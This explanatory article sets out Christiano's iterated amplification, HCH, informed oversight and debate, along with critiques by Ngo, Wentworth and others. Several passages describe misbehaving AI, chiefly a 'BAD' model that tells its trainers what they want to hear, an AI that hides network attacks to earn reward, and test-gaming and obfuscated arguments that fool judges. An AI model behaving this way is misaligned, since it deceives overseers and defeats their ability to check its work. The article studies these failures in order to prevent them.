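# Paul Christiano's proposal to oversee AI on tasks with distant outcomes by breaking them into parts

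## Why late outcomes and short-term measures both fail as training signals

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behavior and adjusting them to make high-scoring behavior more common. This works well when the score comes quickly and reflects what people want, as in chess, where a game ends within hours and nobody disputes who won. But a city that builds a transit system learns only years later whether the plan was good, far too late to correct the AI that drew it up. How to train AI for tasks with such delayed results is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

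Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who managed OpenAI's alignment team until around the start of 2021. Between 2016 and 2018, he developed a proposal in which a person, helped by copies of the AI, judges an action by its likely long-term effects. Developers then train the AI on that judgment instead of waiting for the effects.

The score that training pushes an AI to increase is its *reward*. In a game, a line of code can compute it: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Where no such rule exists, a person called the *overseer* has to judge what the AI did, with or without AI help. A *proxy* is something easy to measure that developers use in place of what they care about. For example, the number of crimes people report can stand in for the number that take place. The *time horizon* of a task or reward is how far into the future its relevant consequences extend. It is a day for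 deciding whether to carry an umbrella and half a century for reforming a pension system.

A police department might want an AI to advise it on patrols, street lighting and youth programs. The developers could base the AI's reward on the real outcome, such as how much crime the city has in ten years, on a proxy, such as the number of crimes residents report next month, or on the overseer's forecast of the long-run effect of each piece of advice. Christiano chose the forecast because of problems with both the outcome and the proxy. The next section explains how he hoped to make the forecast good enough.

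### Waiting for the outcome

Christiano argued that, even in theory, no AI that learns from rewards can learn to handle arbitrarily long delays between an action and its effect. A developer who cares only about human happiness might reward an AI for exactly that, and expect it to learn, among other things, to support basic science that will improve cancer treatment decades later, since that science would eventually make people happier. Christiano asked readers to imagine training an AI with a time horizon of 40 years.

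If each result takes *D* years to arrive and a project runs for *T* years, the developers can correct the AI at most *T*/*D* times, rounded down. A 30-year project allows three corrections if results take 10 years to arrive, and none if they take 40. A reward that arrives every week would allow about 1,560 corrections over the same 30 years, and one that arrives every minute would allow nearly 16 million.

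Running more trials in parallel helps only to a limited extent. If a thousand cities each followed the AI's advice, the developers would have a thousand results after ten years. But they would still have only three chances to change the AI and find out whether the change was an improvement. Recessions, elections and new technology could also affect a city's crime rate over those ten years, so it's hard to say how much of it the advice explains.

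One reader of Christiano's argument suggested that an AI might avoid the wait by practicing on a planning game in which each move stands for a year, so forty years would take forty moves. This would resemble how people plan the coming week in detail and the coming decade roughly. The game would remove the delay, but someone would have to write its rules, including what a youth program does to a neighborhood in year 25. Those rules would amount to a forecast, so the difficulty would be predicting the outcome instead of waiting for it.

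### Training on a proxy

Unlike a late outcome, a proxy can be measured quickly and easily, and it may follow the real goal quite well as long as nobody optimizes for it too hard. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a police chief whose job depends on the number of reported crimes can lower it by preventing crime or by making crimes tedious to report.

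Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what might happen if this law operated across a whole society with powerful AI. The first of its two parts opens with the example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a model that predicts his behavior and search for actions that end in a vote for Alice. These methods are powerful for any goal that can be measured easily and soon. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her winning would help bring about the kind of society he wants. To help him with that, someone has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still matter, but the helper needs some understanding to know what to conclude from them.

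Christiano gives five pairs of this sort:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping them live good lives |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their actual control over resources |

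The goals in the right-hand column pose two different difficulties. The results of some, such as preventing crime, appear late. Others, most clearly a good life, may never be measurable as a number. Shortening the delay would help only with the first kind.

People already find the left-hand goals easier to pursue, and institutions already drift towards them. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the gap, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search through enormous sets of possible actions. An example with invented figures shows why the amount of search matters. Suppose that one strategy in 100,000 raises the proxy without serving the real goal, and that these strategies score best of all. A person who tries ten strategies has about one chance in 10,000 of finding one of them. A program that tries a million will find about ten and rank them at the top, so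 a proxy that works well for the person can fail for the program.

Christiano then describes a slow decline. Companies serve customers as measured by profit, but eventually most of that profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their gains to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The police reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and pressuring citizens. Lawmakers pass laws that seem to solve problems, while voters lose the ability to notice problems.

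All of this could happen without AI killing people. In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that developers can probably prevent such killing with fairly simple methods, such as training AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He worried that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because recognizing the problem would by then require understanding facts too complicated for humans.

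### Why repairs to the proxy run out

Christiano expects that, for a while, people will notice bad measures and improve them. If reported crime is misleading, for example, a city can survey households instead. People will also add special rules against manipulation. But as the system grows more complicated, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning. People then hand them over to a process of trial and error, which needs its own score, and that score will again be something easy to measure, so the repairs suffer from the same problem they were meant to fix. Eventually, large attempts at reform are opposed by millions of automated systems, each pursuing some simple goal that the reform would hurt.

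Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals the whole system would be pursuing. Countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, disagreed in the comments about how long such a state could last. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, he argued, people will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones, and will undo much of the damage from things like maximizing clicks on Facebook. If people have already lost the power to reverse course, he said, they will lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other. His objection concerns the pace of change and does not dispute the mechanism, because which outcome occurs still depends on whether people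 can fix their proxies when it matters.

Christiano meant the post to show what failure would look like if people didn't solve the problem. He told Shulman that his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post's second part concerns AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves. The post offers no remedy, not even decomposition, the method of splitting a question into parts that his earlier proposal relies on. Applying that proposal to the post's problem is the reader's inference, though a natural one, because a reward built from forecasts is meant for exactly the goals in the right-hand column.

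### Would AI carry good motives over to long tasks?

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a long criticism of the story, which he and Christiano debated in the comments, partly on economic grounds. Ngo noted that Google's search engine is optimized for easily measured targets and still gives people far better access to information than they had before. He added that a firm that pursues revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues sustainable growth. Christiano replied that money and long-run survival are also easy to measure, and that whoever pursues measurable goals tends to succeed and so to control a growing share of resources.

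The deeper disagreement was about training. Ngo thought that developers would hardly ever train AI on real tasks with slow feedback, for the reason given above. They would teach it to reason well on tasks with fast feedback, and it would then apply what it had learned to slow ones. He doubted that a preference for measurable goals would carry over, because lowering reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with lowering it over ten years, so an AI could not just extend the short goal into the long one. Ngo suggested that it could instead carry over something more general, following instructions, which it had practiced on thousands of different tasks. It might then keep following instructions over a time horizon that it never encountered in training.

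He also distinguished between measurements used to train an AI and those used to evaluate one already in use. Training feedback must take few resources to produce, because developers need so much of it. An evaluation can take far more, perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much by a third participant's estimate, because it has to happen only once. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working for years, studying what the most powerful systems had done. An AI that had never trained on these evaluations would have had no practice in gaming them, so they could reveal that a proxy no longer tracked what it was meant to measure.

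Christiano conceded that this was the key point and that his post had glossed over it, but he did not accept that an AI would probably learn to follow instructions. "Do what the person who gave the instructions would rate highly" fits the training data at least as well, because training rewards high ratings. Both rules lead to the same behavior on short, simple tasks, so those tasks can't show which one the AI has learned. The behavior differs when the AI can get a better rating by making its work look good than by doing it well. Ngo replied that for most of its training an AI would know a good deal about human instructions, know very little about how its reward is computed, and be bad at fooling people, so it should learn obedience first. He called his intuitions on this "very fuzzy". Christiano thought that models were already responding to quirks in how people labeled and evaluated their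 work.

He also expected a smaller gap than Ngo did between feedback that is easy to get and feedback that is hard to get. He thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans with their results. Using past plans would avoid some of the delay calculated earlier, but the records cover only plans that people carried out, and an AI may propose something unlike any of them. He also said that if training can handle time spans from one second to one month, it has already covered six orders of magnitude (a month has about 2.6 million seconds), and extending it to two years, or 24 months, adds only about one more. He was close to 50/50 on whether training on consequences far enough ahead to be useful would take too many resources.

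That estimate weakens the case against waiting for outcomes, at least for delays of a year or two. It barely weakens the case for a 40-year delay, and doesn't weaken it at all for goals that never become measurable. Christiano illustrated this with a simplified case in which training uses people's verdicts after a week, the decision to keep using the AI depends on their verdicts after a year, and people really care about the verdict after a century. He thought there was a significant chance of getting systems that did well at one year and failed later. Such systems would be hard to detect by observation, because an AI whose goal is high ratings and an AI whose goal is to help will both look good for as long as anyone is checking.

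Neither Ngo nor Christiano ended up certain. Ngo wrote that he had become much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. Christiano, who said he often found himself defending the optimistic side, estimated that if people really tried, the chance of a good result was at least 25 or 50 percent and at most 50 or 75 percent.

Long time horizons may also cause trouble through bad predictions. In Christiano's *AMA* (2021), an online question session, someone asked him to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to say why. His best guess included machine-learning systems that generalize "kind of pathologically" over long time horizons, so that their long-term predictions understate the chance of a general collapse. He also revised the story of the failed repairs. He now thought people would fix only the pretty obvious problems, and the problems that ruined them would still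 be fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently. If long-term predictions fail in the way he described, an AI with good motives could still give bad advice about the distant future, which is a problem for Ngo's hopes and for any reward that relies on an AI's forecasts.

### What longer tasks have shown since

AI systems now complete far longer tasks than they did when Christiano and Ngo were writing. The usual measure, also called "time horizon", comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI is expected to succeed half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, the best models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had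 doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR's time horizon measures how much labor a task takes, while Christiano's problem is the delay before anyone knows whether the labor was worth it. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 110 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours in about six years, but it still wouldn't measure that delay. A program that takes an engineer a week to write may take a computer only a few seconds to test. A mayor can approve a rail line in a minute, but its effects on the city will last forty years.

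Almost all the tasks behind METR's main figures also belong in the left-hand column of Christiano's table. They are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and most involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance fell substantially when the scoring covered the work as a whole. Goodhart's law can affect even the well-specified tasks, so reviewers check the runs for cases where a model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

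For its 2026 update, METR added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America relays an explanation close to Christiano's, that training by reward has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

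The gap may yet close, which would give some support to Ngo's expectation that skills learned from fast feedback carry over. But the two men disagreed mainly about what an AI would be aiming at, and these tests measure what it can do. On the hard-to-score tasks, people grade the work soon after the model finishes it. A model that had learned to give good advice could get the same score as one that had learned to write advice METR's staff would admire, and any difference in the results of their advice might take ten years to appear.

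## How breaking a question into parts is meant to replace waiting

A reward based on the overseer's forecast also contains a value judgment. If an AI proposes a new bus network, the overseer has to estimate how the network will affect the city over the coming decades and decide how good those effects would be. Christiano wasn't sure there was any other option.

The forecast can draw on early results, because developers may carry out the action and watch its short-term effects before scoring it. For example, a city could run the buses for a month and show the overseer the passenger counts. Like any proxy, those counts would make a poor reward on their own, but they are useful evidence about later effects.

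People are bad at putting a number on a distant outcome, so Christiano suggested that the overseer compare two actions instead. If someone estimates how happy Alice will be in a year with a cup of coffee now, and again without it, nearly all of the difference between the estimates will be error. Asking directly which option is better, and by how much, should give smaller errors when the options are similar. Christiano wrote the comparison as *C*(*a*, *a*′), where *C*(*a*, *a*′) = −*C*(*a*′, *a*). Two agents propose rival actions *a* and *a*′. The first receives *C*(*a*, *a*′) as its reward and the second receives *C*(*a*′, *a*), so one agent's gain is the other's loss. If neither can improve on its choice, the AI at least won't do anything clearly worse than an alternative it could think of.

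Careful comparisons take a lot of resources. Christiano reckoned that if judging an action takes ten times the resources of producing it, developers can judge fewer than one action in ten, and the AI has to learn what it can from the rest without a score.

Rewarding an AI according to a person's forecasts also limits it to human-level reasoning about long-term consequences. Christiano's remedy was to treat "reasoning well" as a short-term problem. It takes decades to learn whether a rail line was worth building, but a person can see within an hour that a ridership estimate counts some passengers twice. An AI could learn to reason under such supervision, and developers could then let it reason for much longer than the person could follow.

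### Training an AI on answers it helped to produce

Christiano's method is called iterated amplification. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), it assumes that a person can break a large task into clear smaller parts and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone who can't secure a whole computer network may still be able to divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. They can also tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

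Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, worked the method out for an AI that answers questions. They call the human *H* and the current AI *X*. One round goes as follows:

1. *H* receives a question *Q* and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of *X* answers the subquestion. *H* reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
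3. *H* combines the subanswers into an answer *A* to the original question.
4. The developers train *X* to give *A* by itself when it receives *Q*.

Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) denotes the team of *H* and several copies of *X*. *Amplification* is letting this team answer the question, and *distillation* is training *X* to do alone what the team did together. The improved *X* then joins *H* for the next round.

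At the start *X* answers at random and is no help, so *H* can answer only easy questions. *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then hand the easy parts of slightly harder questions to *X*, which gives *X* something new to learn. The team doesn't have to be efficient for this to work. Christiano and colleagues note that even if ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, *X* can still improve by learning from them.

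Training takes far more answers than the human, *H*, could help to write, so the developers also train a second model, *H*′, to predict which subquestions *H* would ask and how *H* would combine the replies. *H*′ then takes *H*'s place in most runs. It needs much less data than *X* would need to learn the whole task from examples, because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. But *H* has to keep supplying new examples, because *X*'s answers keep changing and *H*′ must predict how *H* would respond to them.

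Distillation can work by imitation or by reward. In imitation, *X* learns to predict the team's answer. With reward, *X* proposes something, such as a transit plan, and the team's judgment of it becomes the reward. This provides the forecast-based reward Christiano wanted. It also lets *X* find plans that the team can recognize as good but would never have drawn up. However, *X* can now gain from any plan that looks better to the team than it is.

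### The ideal behind the method

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted elsewhere in January 2016) describes what this training is supposed to approximate. Christiano imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best available precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

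The number of consultations grows quickly. If each Hugh asks five subquestions and the tree has six levels below the top, it contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 questions.

At an hour per question, that would be almost ten years of full-time work, although no single Hugh would work on the problem for more than an hour.

Iterated amplification never has to run the full tree, because each round needs only *H* and five calls to *X*. If distillation lost nothing, *X* would match a lone human after the first round, a tree of six questions after the second, a tree of 31 after the third, and the full tree of 19,531 after the seventh. In practice, distillation does lose something. Also, if *H* needs all five subanswers and each is independently right 99 percent of the time, the combined answer will be right only about 95 percent of the time. Over several levels, such errors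 can accumulate unless *H* notices them.

A reader asked Christiano how the chain of consultations ends, since if Hugh passes his question to the machine, a perfect copy of him will do the same. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split only what he can't. If Hugh can't prove a theorem, he might see that it would follow from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copies then prove their lemmas, split them again, or report that they are stuck.

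The definition also allows strange solutions. A reader called cousin_it imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gave it, every copy would be imitating Hugh correctly. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when questions lead to further questions without end, and said that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

### Comparing two transit systems

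Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train an AI to imitate people's opinions of the designs, but those opinions may be far from optimal. They could also train it to predict how transit systems turn out, but new data on outcomes take ten years to arrive. With iterated amplification, *H* would ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. Copies of *X* would divide these questions further.

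The answers they need are of different kinds:

| Question | Facts | Forecasts | Value judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | How many people use transit now | How many will use each design, and how often it will break down | How to weigh benefits to different groups |
| Which costs less? | What comparable projects cost, and current interest rates | Costs of construction and maintenance, and disruption to the city | How much a distant cost matters compared with one today |
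| What might go wrong? | Weak points in each design | How likely each problem is | Which risks to accept |

To forecast ridership, one copy might look up current usage, another might correct it for passengers the counters miss, and a third might extrapolate the trend. If the count is 100,000 trips a day, the counters miss 5,000, and usage grows by 1 percent a year, the forecast for ten years from now is about 116,000. Each step is small enough for a person to check.

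The value judgments can matter just as much. Suppose one design brings a benefit worth $100 million in 30 years. If *H* discounts the future at 3 percent a year, that benefit is worth about $41 million today, and at 7 percent only about $13 million. The choice of rate could easily determine which design wins, and ridership data would not settle which rate is right. Christiano and colleagues hoped that *X* would learn such judgments from *H* while learning to make the forecasts.

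This process produces a forecast ten years before anyone can compare it with the result. Splitting the question lets the overseer weigh many more considerations than a snap judgment would, and catch more mistakes, but it adds no observations of the future. If commuters start to work from home, every copy that extrapolated the old trend will be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among the copies would be very little evidence that the forecast is right.

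Christiano and colleagues point out that if developers had an outside measure of quality, they could let an AI search for whatever method predicts it best. Without one, the way *H* splits the question and combines the answers defines what counts as a good transit system. So if neither *H* nor any copy thinks to ask about noise, for example, *X* will get no reward for designing a quiet system.

### What the 2018 experiment tested

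Christiano and colleagues tried the training method on five small problems with known solutions. In one, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and *X* has to work out where a given number ends up after many moves. A question about 40 moves splits into two easier ones about where the number is after 20 moves and where it goes in the next 20. The other problems were finding the distance between two points in a network, finding the root of the tree that contains a given point, working out a variable defined by other variables, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern. A hard-coded program split the questions in place of a human.

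*X* learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, a method known as supervised learning. Supervised learning took tens of millions of labeled examples, while iterated amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, depending on the task. The number of calls is the result that matters most for the proposal, because in a real application each call would take up a person's time. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question, since *H*′ and *X* had to produce the answers that *X* then learned from.

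When the program reached the simplest questions, such as where a number goes in a single move, it immediately received the correct answer. A transit planner can't, because even the simplest questions about a rail line in 2050 depend on what happens by then. None of the five problems involved prediction, so the experiment couldn't show whether forecasts get better when people split them up.

It also left out the human. OpenAI said that using a real person would have introduced complications, and described the idea as being in its "very early stages". Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether an AI could learn messy decompositions. *X* learned only by imitation, though they suspected that many important applications would need the version with a reward. They had also chosen the training questions so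 that every subquestion was likely to be among them, and somebody would have to build such a collection for a real task.

### Asking about next year instead

Christiano also proposed shortening the time horizon by giving the overseer an easier question. It may be hopeless to work out whether an action will lead people to flourish over the coming centuries. The overseer could instead judge which plan would put people in a good position next year, that is, safe, with resources, and still able to steer events. Christiano says they should keep "flexible influence", which they can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

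A city might have to choose between a 40-year contract with a transit operator and one that it can cancel after five years. The overseer doesn't need to know what residents will want in the 2060s to see that the cancellable contract leaves them freer to get it. People who know more can make the later decisions. This works less well for choices that can't be undone, like demolishing a neighborhood for a station, because someone has to judge the distant effects now.

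One reader saw a tension between respecting users' short-term preferences and helping them succeed in the long term. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something more like asking the AI to make money and then make sure the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because car companies are profitable.

A good position means actual control over resources, not just wealth on paper. The overseer therefore still has to judge whether that control is real, which may depend on facts that the AI knows and the overseer can't find out, a problem Christiano later discussed at length. But asking about next year removes decades of guesswork from the forecast, and people can check at least part of the answer when the year ends.

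### Can many short consultations equal long thought?

The proposal depends on many short efforts adding up to something like one long one. cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree of people could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano's guess was roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass one another pointers to information, but he said that it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level, which Christiano didn't answer.

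The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the same difficulty in 2021. He expected a business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert. Fellow alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the owner could study the relevant law for a year, and that iterated amplification offered a similar hope. Wentworth objected that iterated amplification adds people without giving any one of them more time. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy in which each person can think only for a short while but can ask underlings to do the same.

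Ajeya Cotra, whose post had started the discussion, answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, she could visit every neighborhood in every city and consider its safety, its prices and how pleasant it is to walk around. With many clones, she could send one to examine each feature of each neighborhood, then have others combine the findings and compare neighborhoods in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until a single neighborhood was left. Cotra agreed with Wentworth that this assumes problems can be split up. In particular, the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?" has to break into parts of manageable size.

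House-hunting suits the method unusually well because the buyer knows from the start what to look for. Someone who studies law for a year learns which questions to ask, and it's less clear how someone with only an hour would think of them. Shah conceded that he had been speaking loosely, and said the argument for safety requires only that a large team of non-experts can match an expert, whether or not the team's work resembles one person's long reflection. Christiano said that "if all goes well" one can think of the tree as a human thinking for a long time, and that nobody knows whether all will go well. He also doubted that "a human thinking 10,000 years" was a clear standard, or that such a person's values could be taken for granted.

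Wentworth later argued that a huge tree could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some claim. If the claim is persuasive enough, the copies above will pass it on. Among billions of messages, the ones that reach the top could be those that spread best, whether or not they are true.

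The researcher Wei Dai thought Wentworth was relying too much on experience with human organizations. Economists blame many of these organizations' inefficiencies on people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have, and Christiano and colleagues had made a similar point about avoiding office politics. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and that they still had many coordination problems. Wei Dai was skeptical of HCH too, but still wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labor wouldn't be enough to overcome those problems.

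## The limits Christiano acknowledged

Suppose an AI trained on traffic records from thousands of cities proposes retiming the signals on one avenue. Congestion falls whenever a city tries a change like this, but no engineer can explain why. Splitting the question into parts won't help the overseer much, because the AI didn't reach its proposal through steps that anyone can retrace.

Christiano discussed actions of this kind in the comments under his account of how to design rewards. A reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action they didn't understand. The reader reasoned that the AI would perform worse for a while, but amplification would later let the overseer understand more. Christiano answered that the overseer might not understand the action until the AI was much more capable, and by then it would be proposing better actions with even more obscure reasons.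 He thought it plausible that people depend heavily on patterns they can use but can't easily explain, so developers who gave up such patterns would fall behind those who didn't.

The reader then asked why the overseer couldn't see that the action worked and approve it for that reason. The reader suggested that the AI's advantage might be a kind of memory, since it had learned something from every training example, while the overseer started each judgment afresh. If so, developers could give the overseer the same records. Christiano agreed that the overseer could study the data, but he saw no guarantee that the overseer would find everything the AI had found.

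Approving actions because they seem to work is also dangerous. If the owner of a computer network rewards an AI whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack, the AI can earn the same reward by hiding attacks. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to be able to learn everything the AI knows about how good its proposal is, which he called *informed oversight*. Without it, the overseer must either reject unexplained actions, which makes the AI perform worse, or accept them on trust, which makes it less safe. The reader objected that people run this risk even without AI, since someone with a faulty attack detector might try several defenses and keep the one that fools the detector.

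Waiting longer to see some of the results makes an AI's work easier to judge, but it also gives the AI more room to manipulate whatever people rely on to judge it. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano gave the example of an AI that writes a user's emails. An AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than the user which draft will get a friendly reply. The user can judge the draft better after reading the reply, and better still after looking back on three years of the friendship.

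### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano described the difficulty more generally. A model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say may build up a detailed picture of her thoughts, because this helps it predict her words. Developers can compare its predictions with what she says, but they have nothing to compare with the picture of her thoughts. He called information *accessible* if developers can get it in at least one of two ways:

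1. They can check it themselves, using other accessible information. Being able to test it even once during training is enough.
2. They get it as a by-product. The simplest model that correctly answers the questions they can check also answers this one correctly. Christiano called this *transfer*.

Developers can start with what they can check directly and apply both rules until neither adds anything new. Any information still out of reach is *inaccessible*. For example, people can check whether an argument convinces them but not always whether it is correct, and they can check what a bank statement shows but perhaps not who really controls the money.

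Nobody can check a 40-year forecast during training, so it can become accessible only through transfer from forecasts that can be checked. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow were a complete physical simulation, developers could run it for longer to predict next year. But a model might use shortcuts that work for a day and fail over a decade. Christiano called transfer "kind of dicey" and wrote that he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible. One reader added that even a correct transfer helps little if people can't tell it from an incorrect one. This uncertainty affects his original proposal, which uses a long-term forecast as the reward.

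Christiano compared three models to show why it is hard to train a model to report what it knows. *M* answers only questions with accessible answers, such as what Alice will say. *M*\* uses everything *M* has learned and also reports truthfully what Alice is thinking. To get *M*\*, developers could penalize wrong answers to questions they can check, and implausible or inconsistent answers to the rest. The penalty for giving answer *y* to question *x* is *L*(*x*, *y*).

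Christiano called the third model BAD. For every question *x*, it gives the answer *y* with the smallest penalty *L*(*x*, *y*). If someone asks whether Alice is happy, BAD in effect answers the question "What answer will the person training me like best?" instead. That answer is accessible, since the developers compute the penalty themselves.

If BAD can predict the penalty accurately, then

*L*(*x*, BAD's answer) ≤ *L*(*x*, *M*\*'s answer)

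for every question. BAD does strictly better whenever the truth looks a little wrong to the overseer. If the checks are perfect, the two models do equally well, and the developers may have little control over which one they get. BAD may also be the simpler model. *M*\* needs extra machinery to turn its picture of Alice's mind into words, while BAD only has to swap one question for another.

A weak model would do badly with BAD's strategy because it wouldn't understand its own training well enough. The danger therefore grows with ability, and good behavior from early models is limited evidence about later ones. Christiano saw some hope because BAD has to work out what is true before it decides what to say, so honest reporting should take slightly less computation. But developers who always chose the model that needed the least computation would lose performance. In his 2021 question session,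 Christiano said that "tell me what I want to hear" models made up a larger share than he had imagined of the generalization problems that larger models and more varied data wouldn't solve.

### Whether next year's position is actually good

Christiano replaced the distant forecast with a question about next year, which he worded more carefully in 2020: "which plan would put us in an actually good position next year?" The word "actually" matters because an AI could make the position look good without making it good.

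Wei Dai asked Christiano whether the problem was that people's short-term preferences, even after reflection, might depend on inaccessible information. Christiano said he thought so, because those preferences depend on how good the situation really is. To judge that, the overseer has to know which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether anyone is manipulating the overseer or their surroundings. The AI may have learned the answers by trial and error, in a form nobody can check.

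A city with the right to cancel the transit contract after five years may be unable to use that right if the operator by then employs everyone who understands the signaling system. An overseer who looks only at the contract would miss this.

Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily checked number. It would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and regulators would turn against it. He feared that people who relied on easily checked measures would lose to AI systems that took the whole situation into account, just as this company would lose to its rivals. Wei Dai had earlier asked what happens if a user doesn't realize some resource is valuable. Christiano replied that if unaligned AI can recognize its value and aligned AI can't, developers have failed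 to build aligned AI that can compete.

Christiano also thought that an AI needs less to become dangerous than to help people flourish. Helping requires access to one particular quantity, how well things are going for people, whereas any accessible long-term goal could make the AI dangerous if gaining influence would serve it. For example, training an AI on total reward over 50 minutes might give it a usable notion of total reward over 50 years.

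Christiano concluded that amplification was unlikely to be a scalable solution on its own. He expected that an AI would eventually learn something important that the overseer and the copies could never work out, so distillation could never teach it to the next AI. He thought the same of debate, a related method in which two AIs argue and a person judges. He still considered iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". He knew of no approach that made progress on inaccessible information, and he thought amplification addressed other gaps between people and AI, such as differences in speed and experience.

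Christiano told Wei Dai that acknowledging these limits didn't mean he had become more pessimistic about amplification or alignment. He was trying to identify the hard cases, which he expected to be hard for other methods too. Another reader was more pessimistic, and thought that any way of obtaining the information would probably either open a new line of attack or make the AI less capable.

### Errors that neither side can find

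Decomposition can fail even when all the relevant information is available. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, studied debate at OpenAI with people playing the AIs. Debate uses the same tree of questions as HCH, but the judge follows only one path through it. One debater presents an argument, and the other looks for a flawed step and leads the judge to it. If an opponent trying hard to win can't find one, the judge has reason to trust the whole argument.

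Barnes told Filan that people who knew physics had debated physics problems before judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The judges knew little physics, much as a human judge might know less than an AI. Barnes and her colleagues watched how debaters played to win, then changed the rules to favor honesty. One promising rule requires a machine debater, because the judge saves a copy of the debater early on and questions it later. The copy doesn't know what was said after it was saved, so a debater that keeps changing its story will contradict it.

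The experiments also exposed a problem that changes of this kind didn't fix. Barnes and Christiano called it the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but can't find the error either.

Imagine an argument with 100 independent steps, all of which have to be right, and each of which is 99 percent likely to be right. The chance that the whole argument is right is

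0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

The argument contains one error on average. But if the honest debater challenges a step at random, that step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The judge will probably examine a sound step and be reassured, even though the argument as a whole is more likely wrong than right.

The judge could refuse to trust any long argument, but that would rule out good ones too. A detailed case for a transit plan could easily need 100 steps. If each step were 99.99 percent likely to be right, the whole argument would be right about 99 percent of the time. If each were only 99 percent likely to be right, the argument would probably contain a mistake. A judge who can't tell 99 percent from 99.99 can't tell these two arguments apart, and so might approve a bad plan after checking a part of the case that was sound.

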